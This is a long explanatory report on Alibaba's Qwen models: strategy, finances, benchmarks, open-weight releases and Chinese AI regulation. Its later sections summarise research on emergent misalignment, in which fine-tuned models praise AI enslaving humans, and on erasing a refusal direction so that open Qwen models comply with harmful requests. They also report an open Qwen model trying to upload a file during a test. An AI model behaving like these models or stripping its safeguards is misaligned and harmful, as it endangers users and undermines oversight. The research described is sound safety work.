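# Alibaba as a frontier AI developer: the Qwen models, open weights and AI safety

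## The company, its AI strategy and the standing of its models

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company based in Hangzhou. Jack Ma and a group of partners founded it in 1999 as an online marketplace, and most of its revenue still comes from commerce. Its cloud-computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, rents servers, storage and software to other businesses. The group's AI researchers develop the Qwen family of models (Tongyi Qianwen, or Qianwen, in Chinese), and Alibaba Cloud sells access to them. Qwen matters well beyond Alibaba's customers because anyone can download many of the models, and developers around the world build on them.

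A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls, and customers send it requests through a programming interface (API).

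Most of the large Qwen models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component picks a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count, which is the number of parameters used per token, largely determines how much computation each token requires. A model with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 71 billion active uses about 3% of its parameters on each token, but its operator still has to hold all of them in memory, which takes 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

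### From DAMO Academy to Qwen4

Alibaba set up a research institute, the DAMO Academy, in 2017. Its best-known early model was M6, a Chinese system for text and images. Researchers at the academy introduced M6 in 2021 and used the mixture-of-experts approach to scale it to 10 trillion parameters by the end of that year. Lin Junyang, one of M6's lead researchers, later became the technical lead of Qwen. Alibaba Cloud announced Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public that September after completing the filing that Chinese rules require.

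The launch came during a corporate upheaval. In March 2023 Alibaba split itself into six business groups, each with its own chief executive and most of them free to raise outside money, and it planned to spin off the cloud group entirely. In September Eddie Wu, one of the company's founders, became chief executive of both the group and the cloud business, and Joe Tsai became chairman. Two months later Alibaba cancelled the cloud spin-off, citing US chip controls, so the AI work stayed inside a company whose large retail business could fund it.

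Alibaba released Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in early 2026. The largest models carry the name Max, and there were five Max releases in about fourteen months. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) introduced the September 2025 flagship. The Decoder reported that it took the Qwen3 architecture past a trillion parameters. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) dates that preview to 20 April. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max, a model for text-only work such as coding, as the top-ranked Chinese language model on its release. Qwen3.8-Max followed in August, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. The Decoder described it as a model for complex tasks that run over several days. Qwen4-Max, the current flagship, was released on 16 November 2026.

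Lin Junyang resigned in March 2026, a loss that outside developers noticed because Lin had been the team's main public voice. Wu told staff that Zhou Jingren would continue to lead the laboratory behind Qwen. Later that month Alibaba gathered its model research and AI products in a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, with Wu in direct charge. Its financial results for the September quarter also group the foundation-model laboratory, the consumer Qwen business and the Qwen office business in one segment, with cloud computing as another, according to 饶 (2026) in a Tencent News report, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

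### What Alibaba sells and what it spends

Alibaba makes money from AI mainly by renting out computing power. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reports that the AI cloud segment had revenue of RMB 60.97 billion in the quarter to 30 September, up 53% from a year earlier, with sales to outside customers up 64%. Products that Alibaba classes as AI-related brought in RMB 17.9 billion of that. The cloud business also sells access to models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, charging per token on its Model Studio platform. A company that builds on Qwen is also a likely customer for Alibaba's servers, storage and databases, even if it downloaded the model for free.

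The other half of the strategy is the Qwen app, which Alibaba relaunched for consumers in November 2025 as an assistant that runs errands and answers questions. 程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that the app now covers more than 20 kinds of service, including shopping, travel and study. QwenWork, the office counterpart, sells agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) to teams and companies. These products lose money. According to 饶, the laboratory and applications segment took in RMB 4.4 billion in the September quarter and lost RMB 10.5 billion on Alibaba's adjusted measure, three times the loss of a year earlier. Alibaba attributes the loss to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the app, which grows with every additional request. Profits from the e-commerce group, which earned RMB 38.9 billion on the same measure, still fund the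 laboratory.

In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend at least RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. Wu said that September that the company would exceed the pledge, and by late 2025 was saying the figure might be too small. The pledge averages about RMB 32 billion a quarter. Alibaba's capital expenditure was well above that, at RMB 67.8 billion in the June quarter of 2026 and RMB 50.5 billion in the September quarter, though some of it may have gone on things other than AI. TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) covers the June quarter. Net profit more than tripled in the September quarter, but 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) points out that gains on investments, at RMB 73.3 billion, exceeded that profit. Free cash flow was negative by RMB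 34.5 billion. In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to fund AI.

Wu gave the reason for all this at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference in September 2025, in a speech about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across the board. Artificial general intelligence, in Wu's view, is a certainty and only a starting point. The speech laid out a path in three stages:

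- In the first, models learn from the written record of human knowledge and acquire general reasoning.
- In the second, which Wu said the industry had entered, they use tools and write code, and so act in the world on people's behalf.
- In the third, they connect directly to raw data from the physical world and improve themselves, and through that overtake human ability.

Wu drew commercial conclusions from this: large models would become the next operating system, and a handful of giant cloud platforms would run them. His speech also described a plan to build systems that improve themselves. Many AI safety researchers regard that as the hardest stage to supervise, since tests designed for one round of improvement could be inadequate for the next. It is uncertain how much weight to give the speech, because chief executives of cloud companies have an obvious interest in a future that needs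 enormous amounts of cloud computing. A keynote is also a weaker guide to intentions than a budget, though Alibaba's budget is consistent with what Wu said.

In March 2025, a month after the pledge, chairman Joe Tsai told an HSBC investment summit in Hong Kong that he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in data centres. He was mainly criticising American projects, whose developers were raising money to build without having signed up customers. His warning is compatible with Alibaba's own spending if the company's capacity fills up, and its sales growth so far supports the argument that it will. But Wu also holds that capital spending must come before revenue, expects each investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years, and does not expect the company's cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. Alibaba is therefore also betting on future demand, although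 with better information than a speculative builder has.

### Chips, export rules and the military allegations

Alibaba's plans depend on chips that the US government restricts. Since October 2022 it has barred exports to China of the most advanced AI processors, chiefly Nvidia's, though it has changed the details many times and at some points allowed weaker or older chips. For most of this period the rules covered hardware shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its models there.

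In November 2026 the US closed much of that route. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a client note that month from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The US announced the rule on 16 November, the day Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, and it took effect three days later, the day Alibaba reported its results. Wu told analysts on the earnings call that cloud revenue would probably grow by 30 to 45% in the coming year, a target that 凤凰网 links to the rule. He also said that Alibaba might lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, and that capital spending could fall somewhat with it, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*.

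The substitute is Alibaba's own chip company, T-Head. Alibaba expects most of its additional AI computing after 2027 to come from T-Head and plans to invest heavily in expanding production, according to *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) by 财新网 (Caixin). T-Head's next processor, the Zhenwu V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to 陈's *阿里最新财报* (2026). The current M890 already runs in large linked clusters that can serve models of more than 2 trillion parameters, the size of the latest Max models. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said on the call, as Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reported. However, serving a finished model is easier than training a new one, and the M890 clusters are evidence only that T-Head's chips can serve models. There is also a gap in timing, because the rule applies now and Wu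 expects T-Head's supply to build up through 2027 and 2028.

Alibaba also disputes Washington's claims that it has ties to the Chinese military. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the People's Liberation Army with operations against US targets and had given the Chinese authorities access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them nonsense. The same month, it emerged that the Pentagon's deputy secretary had told Congress that Alibaba belonged on the department's list of Chinese military companies, known as the "1260H list" after the section of the law that created it. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new version of the list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba said it was not a military company and took no part in China's military-civil fusion programme,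 and it threatened legal action.

The withdrawal did not clear Alibaba, and the Pentagon could still restore the name in a later edition, so the company's legal status depends on the edition in force. A listing's main direct effect is on Pentagon contracts, though it can also put off investors and business partners. It does not ban a company from trading in the United States. There is little public evidence on the underlying question. Chinese law requires Alibaba, like any large Chinese company, to cooperate with state security agencies. That is a reason for concern about data held on Alibaba's servers, but it does not show that the company took part in the specific operations alleged in the memo.

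### How close Qwen4-Max is to the frontier

People in the industry use "frontier" for the most capable current models, and sometimes more loosely for any developer that trains at the largest scale. Alibaba fits the looser definition. Its Qwen4-Max model has 2.4 trillion parameters, accepts text, images and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a further 328 billion parameters outside the main network. They form a lookup table for short, frequent sequences of tokens, which reduces how much the model has to compute.

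Most of the design work on Qwen4-Max went into reducing computation, which matters to a company short of chips. In a standard model, every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for a long document grows roughly with the square of its length. 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, explains the alternative in Qwen4-Max. Three layers in every four compress the preceding text into a summary of fixed size. The fourth attends to the text itself, but only to blocks that seem relevant to a small indexing component. Qwen4-Max has a quarter fewer active parameters than Qwen3.8-Max, but before any fine-tuning it predicted text about 5 to 13% better in Alibaba's internal evaluation, measured by the average number of bits it needs per byte of text.

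Alibaba passed some of the saving on to customers. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max, and $4.50 per million output tokens. On Work360, Alibaba's own test of office tasks, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports a slightly smaller fall in yuan, from RMB 26.58 to RMB 11.16. Customers can only pay for access to the model, because Alibaba has kept the weights closed.

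Its ability is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max came near the top of coding benchmarks and beat both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Alibaba's own charts are less flattering. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) relays two results from them. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. The 1.5-point lead on DeepSWE could be noise, but the deficit of almost 19 points to Kimi K3.1 is too large for that. 박 counted four benchmarks, of the 16 in the announcement, on which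 Qwen4-Max came first. Alibaba chose to publish these results, so they probably favour the model.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranks it lower. Its Intelligence Index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot easily train for. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a score of 43 for Qwen4-Max. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) reports that the model scored nine points higher than Qwen3.8-Max and that the tests cost about two thirds less to run.

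| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 34 |

The table's scores for other companies' models date from 27 October, and the top of the ranking has changed since. On 28 October Artificial Analysis placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 a week before Qwen4-Max came out. Qwen4-Max was therefore at least 16 points behind the leading model at launch, nearly twice what Alibaba had gained in one generation.

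Qwen models have placed higher in other rankings. On Code Arena's web-development board, Qwen4-Max came sixth, just behind GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked first on Artificial Analysis's separate ranking for agents, with 55.4 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单：阿里Qwen3.8Agentic能力得分全球第一*. That score and the 34 in the table come from different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable. Some of the change in standing since August must come from the stronger models that US companies released in the autumn. Some may also come from the move to private tests, if Qwen models do better on questions that resemble published ones, but the totals alone cannot show how much.

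Converting points into time is even less precise. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That figure covers all Chinese developers and predates Qwen4-Max and the autumn's releases, and Alibaba is not the leading Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba is a frontier developer in its spending and the size of its models. Qwen4-Max is capable and unusually cheap, but it is probably some months behind the best American systems overall and level with them on a few tasks.

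## Open weights: what Alibaba releases, why, and what others do with it

Alibaba says it has published more than 460 Qwen models, the smallest of which run on a phone. Developers download them from Hugging Face, an American site that hosts most of the world's open models, or from ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese equivalent.

### What a release contains

A typical Qwen release consists of the weights, configuration files that describe the network's layout, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a model card with instructions and benchmark scores. These are enough to run the model and, with standard tools, to train it further. Alibaba does not release the training data or the full code and settings it used to train the model. Its technical report on Qwen3 gives the quantity of text (36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects) and describes the kinds of material, but outsiders can't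 check whether the training data included a particular document or test question.

The largest release, Qwen3.8-Max, had further gaps. Qwen published the open version in August 2026 as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It accepts only text and always reasons at length before it answers. Alibaba's paid service adds image and video input, built-in tools and the option to turn the reasoning off. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The model card reports results on 31 benchmarks, none of which tests for misuse or dangerous capabilities.

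Alibaba's executives call Qwen "open source", and so does much of the press. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, requires an AI system's developer to release the training code as well as the weights, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. By that standard, Qwen models are open-weight but not open source.

Alibaba wrote its own licence for the first open Qwen models in 2023. It allowed free commercial use, but a company with more than 100 million monthly users had to ask for permission, and nobody could use the models' output to improve a competing language model. In 2024 Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and resale. It kept special terms for a few, including the 72-billion-parameter models. In April 2025 it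 released all the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0.

Qwen3.8-Max broke with that by using a custom licence, which resembles the permissive MIT licence but adds two conditions. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A business that sells access to the model, or an "AI work assistant" built on it, needs a separate agreement with Alibaba once its revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months. Internal use and some single-purpose tools are exempt, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) notes that selling access includes fine-tuning services as well as ordinary hosting, and that the licence has no geographic limits. The $50 million condition will never affect most users. It applies mainly to large cloud companies, which could otherwise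 sell Alibaba's best model in competition with Alibaba.

### How open the best models have been

Stan's report on the launch of Qwen4-Max contrasted its closed weights with the open weights of "earlier Qwen flagships", but only one earlier Max model had open weights. Alibaba kept the Max line closed from Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 until it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. It closed the line again three and a half months later.

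| Model | Date | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, up to 72B | September 2024 | Open | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed | – |
| Qwen3, up to 235B | April 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview, Qwen3.7-Max | April to July 2026 | Closed | – |
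| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, text only | Custom |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |

The mistake is easy to make because Alibaba often opens a large model first and adds a closed Max model later. When it launched Qwen3 in April 2025, it said that all the models in the series were open source (Fortune, 2025). That was true until Qwen3-Max arrived in September.

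Alibaba promised smaller open models when it launched Qwen4-Max but gave no sizes or dates, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Alibaba released the first within three weeks. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, that accepts images and video and runs on local machines. It has about one seventieth as many total parameters as Qwen4-Max.

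### Why Alibaba opens models, and why it closes them

Alibaba's executives have given two kinds of reason for opening Qwen, one of which is to spread the technology. Joe Tsai argued in March 2025 that free models let people build applications that the largest companies would not think of, according to Alibaba (2025). That September, Eddie Wu promised to keep "open-sourcing Qwen" and make it the "operating system of the AI era", according to Alibaba's account of its Apsara conference.

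The other reason is commercial, as Tsai openly acknowledged in Dubai in February 2026. A company that only makes models struggles to earn money from giving them away, but one that also owns a cloud can charge for the computers on which people train and run them. "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business," Tsai said, as quoted in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). This strategy is limited because developers can download Qwen and run it on Amazon's servers or their own computers. Alibaba has published no figure for how many users of the free models become cloud customers, so how much the models help its cloud business is unknown.

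Alibaba has said much less about why it closes its best models. In March 2026 Wu told investors that selling access to models would become a key driver of the cloud business, but he didn't give this as a reason for closing any of them. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published around April 2026, offers more direct evidence from unnamed people, who said senior management had pressured Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead until March, over the resources that went into open models. One said that Lin's team had been "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source", which brought the cloud business no value. Alibaba declined to comment. The same person expected the company to keep releasing advanced open models in some areas, which it has done.

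Four months later Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which does not fit a simple retreat from openness. The most likely explanation is competition, though this is an inference. A few weeks earlier Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, then the strongest open model. The licence also made the release less costly for Alibaba. Before the release, two unnamed sources said that Alibaba would seek a share of large users' revenue, though they did not know the rate, according to *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

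Alibaba has given no public reason for closing Qwen4-Max. Caution about misuse may have been a motive, since on the same day the company announced new safety measures for the model, including the removal of some cyberattack material from its training data. But Alibaba did not present the closure as a safety decision, and the earlier Max models were closed too. By contrast, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, as TechNode reported in December. A revenue motive therefore fits the evidence on Qwen4-Max better than a safety motive.

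### How widely people use Qwen

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models in the world, by the available counts. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the open-model ecosystem, found that Chinese models had passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025. During 2025, Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the default choice for many tasks, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

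In the newest full count, from 14 August 2026, Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models so far in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. It also counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Developers were adding about 200 more a day.

Alibaba's own totals are higher, at more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributed the 3 billion to the previous six months, which is probably wrong. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes it as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope, which fits Alibaba's statement in February that Qwen had passed one billion. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded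 open model, by a smaller margin* reports that Hugging Face found about half as many derivatives as Alibaba did. ModelScope may account for some of the difference.

These figures don't show how many people use the models. Hugging Face registers a download when a computer requests certain files from a model's repository, and it does not check who is asking. A company that starts a new server every hour and fetches the model each time adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads the model once, copies it internally and serves a million customers adds only one. Automated software tests and coding agents, which now fetch models by themselves, also inflate the total. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Many of them do narrow jobs such as sorting search results.

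Derivatives are a better sign of serious use, since somebody had to make each one, but many are only compressed copies of an existing model. The counts are good evidence that developers choose Qwen more often than Llama or Google's open models, but they don't show how many people use Qwen or how much important work depends on it.

### Two experiments that needed the weights

Researchers are among the heaviest users of Qwen, since they can train it, examine its internals and publish the altered version for others to check. That popularity has a drawback, which Rulin Shao and colleagues showed in the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*. In a common method for improving a model's mathematics, the model attempts many problems, a program rewards the correct answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with useless ones, rewarding answers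 at random in one version and rewarding only wrong answers in another.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. These flawed rewards did little or nothing for most of the Llama and OLMo models the team tried.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems by writing computer code, which it could not run, and that these answers were correct more often than its other answers. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training. They traced the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm's cap on how far each update can move the model, which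 favours whatever the model already does often. When they removed the cap, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered a different explanation later in 2025, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero, so it had very likely seen the MATH-500 questions in training. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot determine how much each contributes because Alibaba has not released the training data. Either way, a training method that has only been shown to work on Qwen2.5 may not work at all, and many papers from that period tested few other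 models.

The other experiment bears directly on safety. In *Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the models about unrelated things, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's paid service, gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, and some of those answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

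Models in two control groups behaved normally. One group was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer-security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. Of the open models that Betley and colleagues tried, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B behaved most like GPT-4o, though it showed a weaker effect.

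The basic discovery did not depend on open weights, since GPT-4o is closed, but much of the follow-up did. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that the Qwen coder model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time and that a third of its answers were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they raised the misalignment rate to up to 40%, with almost entirely coherent answers, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some as small as half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, the same group found a pattern of internal activity associated with the misaligned answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing this pattern, which outside researchers can't do to a model behind an API, sharply reduced the misbehaviour, even in versions of the model trained on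 different bad advice.

### The argument about risk

These experiments also show how easily a modest amount of training changes a model's behaviour, and the main safety objection to open weights starts there. It has three premises:

1. Nobody can recall released weights. Alibaba could delete a repository, but the copies would survive, and Apache 2.0 grants rights that are explicitly irrevocable. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.
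2. Further training can remove a model's refusals. It may not even take training. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models, including Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on a single direction in their internal activity. With that direction erased, the models complied with most harmful requests. Developers post Qwen models altered in this way on Hugging Face, where they count as derivatives.
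3. The safeguards around a hosted service stay with the service. Alibaba can screen prompts, log requests and close accounts on its own cloud. It also publishes a guard model, Qwen3Guard, but a person who wants harmful output will not install it.

If all three hold, only the model's capabilities place a lasting limit on what a determined user can get from an open model. The first and third follow almost directly from how files work. The second has a partial exception. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering text on biological threats out of the training data produced models that resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. This kind of safeguard remains in the downloaded model, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

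Defenders of open release reply that it lets outsiders find problems. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file during a test, which Cohere could run without Alibaba's permission. Open release also lets a hospital or a foreign government run Qwen on its own machines and send no data to Alibaba. This removes the main worry about Chinese state access to customer data, but not worries about how the model itself behaves.

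The most direct reply to the three premises concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with search engines and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that most studies of misuse had failed to measure it. Qwen3.8-Max probably added little risk, because people could already download Kimi K3, which scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max. Stronger closed models are a poorer comparison, because their developers can refuse a request or ban a user.

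But the marginal-risk argument applies to each release separately. Moonshot can point to Alibaba's last model and Alibaba to Moonshot's, so open models could become dangerous through steps that each look harmless. Hardware requirements slow this down less than the size of the Max models suggests. Few people can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model at home, but hosting companies rent access to it. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a good consumer machine, scored 52 on the same index, five points above Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's closed flagship of a few months earlier. The case for opening the next Qwen model therefore depends on what that model can do and whether anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities before Alibaba releases the weights.

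## Legal duties, voluntary promises and political control of answers

No published Chinese rule requires Alibaba to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights. The law does require a lot of testing, but mostly of public chatbots' answers about politics and other sensitive subjects. Alibaba has also made voluntary promises about safety and written its own rules for users. These obligations differ mainly in who can enforce them.

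| Obligation | Example | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | China's 2023 rules on generative AI services | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and other state agencies | Orders to correct the fault, fines or suspension of the service |
| Voluntary commitment | The AIIA safety commitments of December 2024 | Nobody formally, though a state institute runs the scheme | Reputation and official goodwill |
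| Company policy | Alibaba's list of prohibited uses of Qwen | Alibaba, against its customers | A customer can lose access, while Alibaba risks only its reputation |

### What a public Qwen service must do

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. The Qwen app clearly falls under them, but posting weights on Hugging Face for developers abroad probably doesn't.

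The Measures are short and general. The detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published in English translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on its predecessor, TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so missing one of its targets is not an offence in itself. But the standard exists partly to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a public service approved.

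Together, the rules and the standard set out this path for a new Qwen service:

1. Alibaba samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It filters the remaining data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. Personal information generally needs the consent of the people concerned.
2. It trains the model with safety as one of the main measures of quality, and tests the answers against banks of questions that it must update every month.
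3. It makes two filings. One describes the algorithm, under rules that began with recommendation systems in 2022. The other covers the generative AI service. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, a study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, describe what companies submit for it: their rules for annotating data, their test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff reportedly run extensive tests of their own.
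4. It labels what the service generates. Under rules in force since September 2025, content that could mislead people needs a notice that they can see or hear, and files need a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider. A user may ask for a version without the visible notice, but Alibaba must then keep a record for at least six months.
5. Once the service is running, Alibaba screens what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and handles complaints. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

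For the refusal tests, Alibaba needs two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, covering 17 kinds of risk, from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and may refuse at most 5% of the second.

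The second limit matters because without it, the easiest way to pass the first test would be to refuse everything about China. The standard therefore pushes developers towards models that discuss politics in acceptable terms. Such a model is harder to build than one that stays silent, and its political control is harder for users to notice.

A separate test uses at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks listed in the standard. These thresholds allow some errors, and because the questions are sampled, a model that falls short of a threshold can pass by chance. A model that would refuse 94% of a large bank, just below the target, would pass a random sample of 300 questions a little more than a quarter of the time.

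Regulators can order a company to fix a service or suspend it. Fines come from other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, whose revised version has allowed penalties of up to RMB 10 million for the gravest content violations since January 2026. That sum is trivial for a company of Alibaba's size, so suspension is the greater threat, especially for an app on which it has spent so heavily. Guangdong's internet regulator took down a non-compliant AI app in July 2025, according to a digest published that month by the law firm Merits & Tree.

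### What the law leaves out

None of these duties depends on how much computing power was used to train a model or whether it could help someone make a weapon. The standard's 31 risks include the promotion of terrorism and harm to people's health, but not help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model escaping its operator's control. Colville and colleagues examined sample test questions that appear to come from the committee behind the standard. The only question about biological weapons is how to accuse a country, without specific evidence, of developing them.

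Those samples show the regulator's priorities but are not a full list, and a company's own tests may well go further. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar who has studied the rules closely, explained that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

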